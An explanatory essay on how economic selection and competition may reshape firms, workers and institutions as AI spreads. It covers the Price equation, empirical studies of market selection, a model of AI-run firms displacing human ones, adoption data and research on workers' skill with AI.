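# How economic competition could reshape human behaviour and institutions alongside AI

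## What selection means in an economy

Competition changes an economy partly by changing its mix of firms, working habits, occupations and public bodies. These differ from one another, and as some grow or attract imitators while others shrink or disappear, their average characteristics change. Biologists call the equivalent process in nature selection, and economists have borrowed the idea since at least 1950. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects this process by making some ways of running a firm cheaper relative to others, and by making some people's work more valuable and other people's less.

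Suppose two firms in one town prepare tax returns. One gives most of the routine work to AI software and cuts its price by a third. The other keeps its staff and its price, and loses customers. Five years later, AI prepares nearly all the town's returns. This could have happened because the second firm closed and its customers moved to the first, or because its owner changed her mind, bought the same software and stayed in business. AI's share of the work would be the same either way.

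The closure is an example of selection, in which a population changes because some variants survive, grow or are copied more than others. The purchase is an example of adaptation, in which one person, firm or institution changes through learning, imitation or redesign, and nobody is displaced. Most real cases involve both.

### Three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that differ. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter on the philosophy of biology, quotes Lewontin's 1985 wording, in which variation, heredity and differential fitness are together necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection.

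For an economy, "transmission" is a better term than "heredity" because genes are only one way to pass on a trait. Others include teaching, imitation, company routines and copied software. Lewontin's conditions allow for these, since they require a correlation between parent and offspring, which cultural inheritance can supply as well as genes can.

Each condition can fail. If every tax firm uses the same AI in the same way, AI may transform the trade, but there is no variation in AI use for selection to act on. If firms that use AI grow no faster than the rest, there is no differential success. And if firms take up and drop AI at random from year to year, those that grow this year will be no more likely than other firms to use it next year, so the effects of selection won't accumulate.

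Selection does not require scarcity. Lewontin pointed out that two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if they divide at different rates. In the same way, firms that use AI can come to dominate a growing industry even if no firm ever fails.

### Profit without maximisers

Economists came to the idea of selection through a debate about whether firms maximise profit. Textbook theory assumed that they do, and critics replied that managers don't behave that way. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, went further and argued that "maximise profit" is not a usable instruction under uncertainty, because every course of action has a range of possible outcomes. If one action offers a higher average profit but also more risk than another, neither is the maximum.

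Profits are clear after the event, though. Profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever anyone was thinking. The test is also relative. A firm only has to beat its actual competitors, so it can perform poorly and still succeed if they do worse.

Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so only the travellers on that road can keep going. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveller planned anything. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic will move too, even if every driver picks the same route as before. Alchian says the environment has "adopted" the survivors, although they look as if they had adapted to it.

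He argued that surveys of managers can miss how an industry is changing. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman who answers a questionnaire truthfully says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happened to use less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals and survive more often, so the industry's average use of labour still falls. The same argument applies when AI becomes cheap relative to labour. A survey in which no manager reports replacing staff with software cannot rule out that the industry is moving that way.

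In the same paper, Alchian warns against treating survival as proof of merit. He borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, who imagined two million Parisians paired off to toss coins, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss is back to even. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, purely by chance. A firm that has prospered with AI for a few years may also have just been lucky.

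Alchian then added purposeful behaviour to his model. He argued that because firms are unsure what works, they copy whatever visibly successful firms have in common, and that conventional mark-ups and accounting ratios are remnants of such copying. Firms also copy badly, and some of their mistakes turn out to be improvements. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection. He did not claim that this process would produce an optimum, because competition can only select from what firms have actually tried.

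Milton Friedman's 1953 essay on economic method argued that firms behave as if they maximised their expected returns, just as an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the mathematics of colliding balls. Firms that come close to maximising, by habit or by luck, gain the resources to expand, and the others lose theirs. On this view, natural selection gives economists a reason to assume maximisation without studying how firms make decisions.

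The economist Sidney Winter tested Friedman's claim about competition in a dissertation he finished in 1964, using simple formal models of an industry under selection. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that the conclusion was sensitive to several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. The claim that competition will force every firm to make the best use of AI is therefore a conjecture. It requires that someone try the best use, that it persist once found, and that the laggards run out of money before circumstances change again.

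### What a firm passes on

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Winter and Richard Nelson set out to supply the missing account of persistence. They drew on a group at the Carnegie Institute of Technology that had observed large companies. Winter reports that these companies' day-to-day choices of inputs, output and prices came from standard operating procedures rather than from calculating the best alternative. Nelson and Winter treated these routines as what persists. Collins, in *Nelson and Winter’s An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, calls them the economic equivalent of genes. In their theory, firms search for better routines or imitate those of other firms, and successful firms grow at the expense of less successful ones.

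Routines resemble genes only loosely. Firms do not breed, and managers rewrite routines on purpose to solve problems. Routines are also harder to copy than the comparison suggests. Nelson and Winter (1982) approach the reason through individuals in the chapter *Skills*. A skill is a smooth sequence of coordinated behaviour, and much of the knowledge behind it is tacit, meaning that the person who has it cannot fully put it into words. A typist who types "through" without thinking slows down badly when typing it backwards. A student can spend a few minutes memorising a paragraph on how to land a plane and still be unable to land one.

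If company routines are tacit in this way, a rival can buy the same AI system as the market leader and fail to get the same results, because those results depended on how the leader's staff organised their work around it. Selection therefore matters more when routines are tacit, since a good practice that is hard to copy spreads mainly through the growth of the firm that already has it.

In 2005 the management scholars Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss objected to treating routines as the unit of selection, arguing that a theory of organisations should rest on the individuals in them. Winter agrees that the theory needs a basis in individuals, but wants it to include their habits and skills. He cites a 1994 experiment by Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan, which attributed the coordination that pairs of people developed through practice to procedural memory, the kind that stores skills.

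### The Price equation

A piece of algebra keeps the account between selection and everything else. George Price published it in the early 1970s, and Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives the derivation. Let z be any trait one can measure, such as whether a firm uses AI (1 if it does, 0 if not). Let w be fitness. For a firm, Andersen (2004), in *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis*, takes this to be one plus its growth rate. A bar marks an average over the population, with each firm weighted by its size. Then:

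Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The change in the average trait equals a selection effect plus a transmission effect. The selection effect, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of growth with the trait, which is positive when firms that have the trait grow faster than firms that lack it. The transmission effect, E(w Δz), is the average change in the trait within firms, weighted by growth. Andersen calls it the innovation effect and also includes imitation and learning in it.

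The change in the average is the sum of new shares times new trait values, minus the sum of old shares times old values. Adding and subtracting the sum of new shares times old values, then regrouping, gives the two terms. Unusually, a firm stays in the group it started in, so one that takes up AI during the period counts as a non-user that changed.

In a hypothetical industry of 100 equal-sized firms, 20 use AI and grow by 10% in a period. The other 80 do not grow, but 5% of them adopt AI.

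| | Size before | Growth | Size after | Of which using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 20 | 10% | 22 | 22 |
| Others | 80 | 0% | 80 | 4 |
| Industry | 100 | 2% | 102 | 26 |

Average fitness is 1.02. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 1.02 = 0.016, and dividing by 1.02 gives a selection effect of about 1.6 percentage points. The change within firms, which comes from imitation, is 0.8 × 1.0 × 0.05 = 0.04, or about 3.9 points after dividing by 1.02. Together they raise the users' share of the industry from 20% to about 25.5%, which matches the table (26 out of 102). Imitation accounts for more than twice as much of the rise as selection.

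Suppose instead that the firms using AI had shrunk by 10%. Selection would then have lowered AI's share by 1.6 percentage points, but imitation would have added 4.1, so the share would still have risen to about 22.4%. A practice can spread even while it harms the firms that adopt it, as long as enough others copy it, so rising adoption is poor evidence that competition rewards AI.

If the original rates hold in every period, AI users pass half the industry after 15 periods through selection alone, 10 through imitation alone, and 6 through both together. Selection eventually reduces the variation it depends on. The covariance equals the growth advantage (0.1) times the variance of the trait, and for a yes-or-no trait the variance is largest at a share of one half. Selection adds 2.4 percentage points a period at that share, and 0.8 when 90% of the industry uses AI. New variation then has to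 come from innovation, for instance from firms that use AI differently.

The equation covers only one step of change, so "if the rates hold" is an assumption from outside it. It also doesn't identify causes. If well-run firms both buy AI and grow faster, the 1.6 points appear under selection even if the AI contributed nothing. The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and his co-author Roger Highfield have dismissed the equation as a tautology, always true but uninformative. Frank, who believes he was the first to call it a tautology, doesn't think that counts against it, since many useful results in mathematics restate one quantity in another form. The equation is useful for the economics of AI because it separates the growth of firms that already use AI from adoption by other firms, which adoption figures alone do not.

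Evolutionary economists often model selection alone with a "replicator" equation, in which a firm's market share grows faster the further its fitness is above average, and shrinks faster the further it is below. However, in *Growth and survival of the ‘fitter’*, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) review studies in which the measured effect of fitness is mostly weak.

### Levels and speeds

Whether a change counts as selection or adaptation depends on the unit one counts. If a bank doubles its use of AI by closing the branches that work without it, the bank has adapted when compared with other banks. But there has been selection among its branches, and the staff of the closed ones have been displaced. Andersen shows that the Price equation handles this by nesting. The change within each firm splits into selection among its plants and change inside them, and so on down to work groups and single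 employees. If one counts practices instead of firms, a method that firm after firm copies is being selected over other methods, even though each firm is only adapting.

Selection can thus act on people, firms, states and software at the same time, and selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* whose abnormal particles multiply faster than the normal ones inside a cell, but a mould that carries only abnormal particles dies. Tumour cells are a more familiar example. They divide faster than their neighbours and crowd them out, which can kill the patient.

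In a market, selection favours profitable practices, whether or not they benefit people. Firms often profit by giving customers something better or cheaper, which is good for those customers. But firms can also profit by deceiving customers, by saving on wages that people lived on, or by leaving the public to pay for the damage they do. A similar problem can arise inside a firm, where a salesman can earn the top bonus by methods that ruin the business.

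Selection varies even more in speed than in level. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments on self-copying RNA molecules in the presence of a chemical that hinders copying. The ordinary type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0, a difference that would multiply the ratio of mutants to ordinary molecules roughly 40,000-fold in an hour. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. Selection pressure, meaning how strongly a trait affects survival, growth or copying, therefore depends on the environment as well as the trait, and the pace of selection depends on how fast copies are made.

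Software can turn over in weeks or months, while firms rise and fall over years or decades, and genetic change takes human generations. States seldom disappear, so public institutions change mostly by reform and by borrowing from one another. Selection pressures also change over time. Andersen notes that selection favours whoever exploits a niche fastest while it is nearly empty, then favours those best adapted to crowded conditions once it fills up. The traits that help the first firms to use AI succeed may not be the ones that help once all firms use it.

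### Four claims to test

Four claims about AI and competition can be put in terms of selection. One is that firms that use AI well will displace those that do not, and that employers will increasingly hire, keep and pay people with AI-complementary traits, meaning skills, habits or dispositions that make someone more productive alongside AI. Evidence for this claim has to show that AI users are growing at the expense of others because of the AI, not just that they have adopted it.

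When AI systems assess and assist people, those people may come to act in the ways the systems reward. Some may also feel pressure towards augmentation, a deliberate change to a body, a brain or an embryo's genes meant to raise ability. Most of this would be adaptation rather than selection, at least within a lifetime.

The claim about resources is that income, energy, land and computing power will move from human uses to machine uses wherever the machine uses pay better. The relevant measure is the share of these resources that goes to people, since people can grow richer while their share of the total falls.

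The last claim is that companies and governments that no longer depend on people's work, or on the taxes from it, will come to serve AI systems instead of people. This is the hardest claim to test because there are few states, they rarely fail, and a state that gradually stops serving its citizens may have no rival that treats people better and could outcompete it.

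## How strongly competition selects among firms, and what AI changes

Firms that use AI well will displace those that don't only if customers move from worse firms to better ones. Most theories of how industries change predict that they will. This prediction long predates AI, and economists have tested it on ordinary firms, mostly in manufacturing. They find that competition does select among established firms, but only weakly, and that efficiency is not the main thing it rewards.

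### Improvement within firms and shifts between them

An industry's labour productivity, meaning its output per worker, rises when its firms improve. It also rises when workers move to firms that were more productive to begin with. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, separated these effects with an identity that economists commonly use for the purpose:

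ΔΠ = Σ s̄ᵢ Δπᵢ + Σ π̄ᵢ Δsᵢ

Here Π is the industry's productivity, πᵢ is the productivity of firm i, and sᵢ is that firm's share of the industry's workers. Δ marks the change from one year to the next, and a bar marks the average of the two years. The sum containing Δπᵢ is the "within" effect, which comes from learning, innovation and imitation. The sum containing Δsᵢ is the "between" effect, which corresponds to the selection term in the Price equation.

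Suppose an industry has two firms with equal workforces, one producing 120 units per worker and the other 80, for an average of 100. A year later both have become 5% more productive, and the better firm employs 55% of the workers. The average is now 107.1. Improvement within the firms accounts for 5.05 of the extra 7.1 units. The shift of workers to the better firm, called the between effect, accounts for the other 2.05, or 29%.

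Real industries show much less shifting than that. Dosi and colleagues applied the identity to about 36,000 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees, from 2000 to 2007. In the median industry, the between effect accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States and 6% in the United Kingdom. In Germany it was −1%, which means that workers moved, on balance, to less productive firms. By this measure, selection was no stronger in the more lightly regulated American and British economies than in France. No industry had consistently strong selection across the four countries. In textiles, for example, the between effect was 57% in France and negative in the other three.

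These figures leave out firms that opened or closed, because the databases do not distinguish a closure from a gap in the records. The figures therefore cannot show whether firms close, but a different study fills part of this gap.

### Why plants close

Most productivity figures are based on revenue because statistical agencies seldom record each firm's prices. A bakery that can charge more for the same loaf because of its location therefore looks more productive than an equally efficient competitor. If it also survives longer, a researcher may wrongly conclude that the market rewarded efficiency.

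Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson avoided this problem in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (working paper 2005, journal article 2008) by studying American plants that reported physical quantities as well as revenue. They chose eleven products that vary little in quality, including concrete, white bread, plywood, petrol and ice. For each of about 17,700 observations, they calculated physical productivity, such as cubic yards of concrete for a given amount of labour, capital and materials. They also estimated a demand curve for each product, and counted a plant as having high demand if it sold more than the curve predicted at its price, whatever the reason.

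About a fifth of the plants closed in any five-year period. A plant with physical productivity one standard deviation above average was 1.2 percentage points less likely to close, and one with demand one standard deviation above average was 5.0 points less likely. So demand mattered about four times as much for survival as productivity did. Demand also varied more from plant to plant, and differences in demand lasted longer.

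The market was selecting on profitability, and efficiency is only one source of profit. The same study suggests that earlier work had understated the effect of efficiency, because efficient plants tend to charge less and so look less efficient when output is measured by revenue. This was clearest for new plants, which were physically more efficient than established ones but charged lower prices, so much of their advantage disappeared in revenue measures.

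Entry and exit contribute substantially to productivity growth when output is measured in physical units. Productivity in these industries grew by 5.1% over an average five-year period. Improvement within surviving plants contributed 3.4 to 4.0 percentage points, depending on the method, and new plants replacing those that closed contributed about 1.35. When output is measured by revenue, the contribution from replacement is only 0.9 points. If AI spreads mainly through new firms built around it, standard revenue-based statistics could likewise miss part of the change.

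### Efficient firms earn more but hardly grow faster

Checking whether productive firms grow faster is a more direct way to look for selection than looking at shares of workers. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues did this in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* (2010), using annual records from about 1990 to 2004 for Italian and French manufacturers with at least 20 employees. They compared each firm with others in the same narrow industry, such as footwear or machine tools.

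More productive firms grew faster in nearly every industry, but productivity typically explained less than 5% of the variation in growth rates, and most often less than 3%. Among Italian meat processors it explained about 1%. In averages over four or five years, which give selection more time to work, the link was even weaker, and in about half of the industries it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

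More efficient firms did tend to earn higher profits. On the paper's index of explanatory power, productivity's link with profitability was roughly three times as strong as its link with growth. But profitability also explained little of the variation in growth, only about 5% in most industries. These data mostly support only the first step of the usual account, in which efficient firms earn more, invest the money and take over the market.

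Dosi and colleagues reran the test, this time counting a firm's lasting advantages as part of its productivity. The earlier method had assigned those advantages to a catch-all term for everything peculiar to the firm. Under the new method, productivity explained 19% of the variation in sales growth in the median French industry, 18% in Germany, 15% in the United States and 14% in the United Kingdom.

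Nearly all of this came from changes in productivity. A firm that was consistently more productive than its rivals grew barely faster than they did. This is a problem for the theory, because more productive firms should grow faster in a market that selects for efficiency. Even this result may overstate selection. When a firm gets more orders and fills them with its existing staff, its sales and output per worker rise together, even though customers didn't choose it for its efficiency.

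### What shelters weak firms

One explanation is that firms in the same industry often don't compete with each other. Dosi and colleagues give the example of cars, where a Fiat 500, an Audi A4 and a Ferrari sell to different people. Within each of these smaller markets, a firm that improves may well take customers from its rivals. But across all carmakers, differences in productivity levels mostly reflect what kind of car each one makes. This would explain why improvements in a firm's productivity predict its growth, while its level of productivity does not. This explanation is a conjecture, and testing it would take data on individual products.

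Distance also protects firms from competition. More than 60% of American ready-mixed concrete, by weight, travels less than 100 miles, so an efficient plant in Ohio doesn't threaten an inefficient one in Texas. The demand that protected the plants in Foster and colleagues' study may partly reflect local market power, along with small differences in quality.

Efficient firms may also be unable or unwilling to grow. Small firms often struggle to borrow the money they would need to build a second factory and take customers from a rival. Growth also strains management, sometimes enough to lower productivity while the firm is expanding. And many owners may not want to expand. Bottazzi and colleagues suggest that firms settle for results they consider good enough, and that imperfect markets allow them to. They think much of the selection that does happen takes place inside firms, when managers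 scrap an old machine or drop a poor production line.

Some firms are less sheltered from competition than others. In the British and American data, productivity explained more of the growth of firms with fewer than 250 employees than of larger ones. New firms are the least sheltered, and about half close within five years.

These shelters can preserve very large differences in productivity between firms. In the British data, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below. Some of that gap reflects differences in prices and products, but it is still useful for judging claims about AI. A tool that makes its users 20% or 30% more productive would add modestly to a gap that is already wide and has lasted for years despite competition.

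### A model of firms made of people and machines

AI might still weaken the barriers that shelter firms from competition. A firm that wants to double its output usually has to find, train and manage many more people. If software does most of the work, the firm can rent more copies instead. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, examine how this could change the size and make-up of firms.

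In the paper's model, every worker, human or AI, has some skill at each task and some ability to coordinate with others. People are in limited supply, and each has a minimum acceptable wage. AI copies are unlimited at a fixed computing cost. The paper's main example has two tasks, coding and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. A firm's competence L is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, which one low score pulls down sharply. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5. A team of people can therefore outperform an AI that beats each of them individually.

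Output per worker in a firm of m workers is then:

F/m = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. φ sets the size of this gain and is 1.75 in the example. The last term is the output lost to coordination, where c is the members' average coordination score. When c is below 1, that loss eventually outweighs the gain, and output per worker is highest at a firm size of φ/(1−c) − 1. Coders and writers have a c of 0.75, so their best firm has six members. Competence does not appear in this formula, so better task skills make a firm more productive without making it bigger.

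At a c of 1 or more, output per worker never turns down as the firm grows. People don't reach this point, because attention is limited, knowledge is hard to pass on, and colleagues have careers of their own to think about. Copies of one AI system might, since they can share everything they are working on and need not have rival ambitions. Imas and colleagues compare four combinations of ability, in a market with almost unlimited demand and in a small one:

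| AI's abilities | Almost unlimited market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
| About the human average in tasks and coordination | Human firms, and AI firms of about seven copies | AI firms |
| Better than every human at tasks, c still below 1 | AI copies working with human coordinators | Teams of human specialists |
| c above 1, but not better than the best humans at every task | One giant AI firm | Human-only and mixed firms |
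| Better than every human at tasks and coordination, c above 1 | One giant AI firm | Human specialists alongside AI firms |

The giant firm appears because, above the threshold, a firm can double its output with less than double the copies, so splitting production between rivals wastes money. The authors don't expect a literal monopoly, and list regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts as likely obstacles.

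Whether people and machines share a firm depends on how their abilities combine. Suppose people score 2 and 1 on two tasks, machines score 1 and 2, and they coordinate equally well. A firm of only people or only machines has a competence of 1.33, while a half-and-half firm has 1.5, so every firm will want to mix the two.

Suppose instead that people and machines have identical task skills but people coordinate much better, scoring 0.8 against the machines' 0.4. In the paper's example with these numbers and φ = 1, a firm that is half people and half machines produces about 1.26 units per member at its best size, while the same people and machines in separate firms would average about 1.36. A well-coordinated human team loses more output from adding machines than the machines gain, so firms stay either all human or all AI. Machine-only firms take over entirely if AI costs no more than the lowest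 wage people will accept and is better, on every ability, than any combination of people.

### Why displacement could be sudden

The paper finds that as AI improves, the best proportion of machines in a mixed firm changes gradually, and so does employment. In one example, AI's score on both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4 while its coordination stays at 0.96. The mixed firm starts with the equivalent of 4.58 human specialists and steadily reduces that number to zero by the time the score reaches about 3.3.

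When human firms and AI firms are separate, employment barely changes until the AI firms become cheaper. The second example fixes AI's task score at 4 and raises its coordination score. A person's lowest acceptable wage and the cost of an AI copy are both 1, so the firm that produces more per person or copy is cheaper. A balanced human team produces 13.8 units per person. At a coordination score of 0.80, an AI firm of the best size produces about 12.2 units per copy, and all twelve human specialists have work. Near 0.85, the AI firm's output per copy matches the human team's output per person. Just past that point, all human firms become too expensive at once, and employment drops from twelve to zero.

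At that moment, AI is still worse at the tasks than the human team, 4 against 5. A small gain in coordination that a test of individual skills would miss is enough to tip the whole market. Falling wages give some warning, because people can keep their jobs by accepting less as the machines catch up, until wages reach the minimum and can fall no further.

The model compares the industry's equilibrium at one level of AI ability with its equilibrium at the next, without describing how long the move between them takes. "Sudden" therefore means that a small change in ability produces a large change in employment, not necessarily a fast one. The model also assumes strong selection, because any profitable entrant can come in and active firms just break even. The manufacturing studies, however, found firms with enormous differences in productivity operating side by side for years. With similar protection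 from competition, human firms would probably fail one by one, starting with those whose customers care most about price. The human firms in the example are also identical, whereas real ones differ and would not all reach the tipping point together.

However, under some conditions in the model, the old evidence would be a poor guide. If AI firms can expand without hiring and sell the same service everywhere, distance and the strains of growth protect their rivals much less than they protected the makers of concrete and shoes. Online services come closest to meeting these conditions. Personal loyalty, licences and a preference for dealing with people would still give rivals some protection.

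AI systems do not seem to be near the coordination threshold yet. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Ord (2026) that the output of a group of AI agents grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling the number of agents therefore multiplies output by about 1.4 to 1.6, but the giant firm requires output to more than double. The estimates don't include the value of finishing sooner, which is often the reason for using many agents. They also cite tests in which multi-agent systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. For AI systems with these abilities, the model predicts smaller firms and gradual change in who does what inside them.

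### How many firms use AI, and how many profit

The best figures on AI adoption in the United States come from a Census Bureau survey that goes out every two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the figure was about a quarter by December 2026, and above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

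Comparisons with earlier years need care because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). It used to ask whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. It now asks about any business function, which adds firms that use AI only for, say, marketing or accounts. Adoption was already rising quickly before the change, growing by 68% in the year to September 2025 according to Allen's (2026) calculation in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

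Profits have not followed the same course. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. These figures are not directly comparable with the Census Bureau's, because McKinsey surveys a different group of organisations that is much keener on AI. But if even these organisations mostly see no effect on profit, the average adopter is unlikely to be doing better.

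AI can be necessary for a firm's survival and still add nothing to its profit. Suppose every tax firm in a town adopts AI, costs fall by a third, and competition lowers prices by the same amount in money. Each firm's profit is unchanged because the gain has gone to customers, but a firm without AI would lose money on every return. Unchanged profits therefore don't show that AI gives firms no advantage. To find out whether it does, researchers have to check whether the firms that did not adopt it are shrinking.

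### Whether firms must adopt or die

Evidence is scarcest on which firms gain customers or close. The firm-level studies that Imas and colleagues summarise mostly measure how firms organise their work. Kim and Koning (2026) and Ewens and Giroud (2025) report that start-ups built around AI employ about 25% fewer people than others of the same age and have fewer layers of management. Hampole and colleagues (2025) and Baslandze and colleagues (2026) find that established firms that adopt AI seem to move staff away from routine work without cutting their total headcount. Both findings fit the model's prediction for AI that coordinates poorly, but neither shows AI users driving other firms out. The start-ups may be beating their rivals with fewer staff, though the staffing figures alone can't establish that.

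Even if AI users grow faster, AI may not be the cause, because better firms may adopt it first. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025 and that these firms had 32% of the employees, so the average user was about twice the size of the average non-user. Most of these firms did not become large in the short time since they adopted AI. AI users also cluster in knowledge-intensive industries. Comparing growth rates can also understate AI's effect, if struggling firms adopt it to save money.

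A useful study would compare firms in the same industry with similar size and past growth, ideally including some that got AI earlier for reasons unrelated to their performance. It would also need to run for several years, because a firm has to pay for software, retrain its staff and reorganise their work before it sees much benefit. Its productivity may fall at first and rise later, a pattern economists call a J-curve, so a study that stops too early would count it as a failure. A study that relies on revenue might make the same mistake, since a firm that passes its savings from AI on to customers looks less productive than it is, like the new plants in Foster and colleagues' data.

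Firms can't reliably predict what AI will do for them. TechInformed reports that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared early adopters' reasons for using AI with what later happened in their industries, and the two did not consistently match. If firms can't tell in advance where AI will be profitable, some of the current rise in adoption is probably imitation.

"Adopt or die" does not yet describe most of the economy. About three quarters of American firms still operate without AI. Selection may have begun among them, but so many young firms fail anyway that a few extra closures would not stand out. It is more likely to be found in computing and publishing, because most firms there already use AI and distance does little to protect them from competitors.

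The closest thing to displacement so far has been in online freelancing. Hui and colleagues (2024) and Demirci and colleagues (2025) find that the number of jobs and freelancers' earnings fell after generative AI arrived, and that the remaining jobs were more complex. A freelancer is a one-person firm, with no colleagues to coordinate and often no lasting hold on customers, so the model would predict sudden losses here. But many of those customers may have started doing the work themselves with AI, in which case freelancers would not have kept the work by adopting AI too.

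## Which workers are hired, paid and kept

Freelancers sell directly to the market, but most people work for an employer, who decides whether to hire them, what to pay them and whether to keep them. Competition between firms affects individual workers mainly through these decisions. A firm that does better with a certain kind of worker has a reason to hire more of them, promote them sooner and dismiss them last. If many firms do the same, the mix of people in an occupation will change even if no individual changes.

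AI could lead employers to favour workers for very different reasons. Suppose an accountancy practice gives its staff an AI system that drafts accounts. Anna gets better drafts from it than her colleagues do, and catches its mistakes. Bill rarely opens it, but he can talk a frightened client through a tax investigation. Carol runs every email through it because her manager counts how often people log in. Anna has an AI-complementary trait. Bill's skill matters more than it used to, because the AI can draft accounts but is bad at calming clients. Carol only appears to have Anna's trait, but the practice may still promote her because she logs in so often.

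### Measuring skill with AI

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure a skill like Anna's. Riedl and Weidmann analysed 11,008 answers that 667 people gave to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person worked alone at first, and then with one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. They used a statistical model to estimate the difficulty of each question together with each person's ability, so that getting harder questions did not lower anyone's estimated ability.

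People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right, while GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama alone got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised a person's chance of a correct answer by 24 percentage points on average, and working with Llama raised it by 16. Because Llama alone scored lower than the average person, people could hardly have improved by copying its answers.

Skill with AI overlaps considerably with ordinary problem-solving ability, but some of it is separate. The correlation between people's ability alone and their ability with AI was 0.34. If both abilities follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people in the top half when working alone would also be in the top half with AI, compared with 50% if the abilities were unrelated. Some people answered six questions alone instead of three, which measures solo ability more precisely. Among them the correlation was 0.64, and the equivalent share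 would be about 72%.

Riedl and Weidmann think part of the separate skill of working with AI is perspective-taking, which psychologists call theory of mind. In this setting, it means working out what information the AI has and what it can do, then writing the prompt accordingly. They used language models to score people's prompts for signs of it. People with higher scores got better responses and did better with AI, but showed no clear advantage when working alone. Individuals also got better responses on questions where their prompts showed more perspective-taking than usual for them.

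These results don't establish that perspective-taking is the cause. A clear prompt may get a good response whether or not its writer thought about what the AI knew. Perspective-taking also correlates only modestly (0.22) with the part of AI skill that is independent of solo ability. If an employer hired the top half of applicants by perspective-taking, about 57% of them would be above average in that separate skill. An interviewer might do worse, because individual human raters who scored a sample of the conversations agreed poorly with one another.

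Employers might also select workers for their personality. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) describes an experiment in which people worked with AI agents prompted to act high or low in each of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers assigned the AI's personality at random but could only measure the human's. The experiment can therefore show how a different AI would affect a given worker, but not whether hiring a more conscientious worker would help, because conscientious people differ from others in many ways. If a worker and an AI were badly matched, rewriting the AI's prompt would also be much cheaper for the employer than replacing the worker.

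### Pay, and the problem of visible use

Since employers can't easily observe skill with AI, they may go by whether someone uses it at all. BNN Bloomberg (2026) quotes a Canadian employment expert who says that people comfortable with AI are getting jobs faster than those who aren't. But education may explain the difference, because university graduates tend to find work more easily and are also more likely to use AI. In Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026), 37% of workers with a bachelor's degree or more had used generative AI at work in the past year, compared with 7% of those with a high school diploma or less.

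Education confuses comparisons of pay in the same way. If people who use AI earn more than people who don't, the difference may come from their degrees, employers or industries. Half of Canada's generative AI users work in professional services, education, or finance and property, which together employ only a quarter of all workers. In the early days of office computers, workers who used them earned more, which looked like a return to computer skills until the economists John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke pointed out in 1997 that German workers who used pencils earned more too. To measure how much AI skills themselves raise pay, researchers would have to follow the same people as they acquire the skills, or train randomly chosen workers.

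AI has not yet had much visible effect on pay in the occupations most exposed to it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that American employers were adjusting how many people they employed rather than base pay. thenote.app's *AI and the US labour market*, which summarises a European Central Bank analysis, likewise reports a gap in employment growth between occupations but no matching gap in wages. These averages could still hide rewards for individuals, especially bonuses and promotions.

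Some employers reward AI use explicitly. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that he expected all of them to use AI and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work. A rule like this can be sensible, because many people won't learn a new tool until someone makes them. But a manager who can't judge whether people use AI well may reward them just for using it a lot.

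In Riedl and Weidmann's data, people who exchanged more messages with the AI got worse responses, other things equal. This is probably partly because people ask again when the first response is bad, but a manager who ranked staff by number of messages would still tend to rank the wrong people highest. The experiment doesn't show that mandates cause people to pad their use, because nobody in it had a quota to meet. Testing that would require comparing the output, not just the activity, of teams with and without a mandate.

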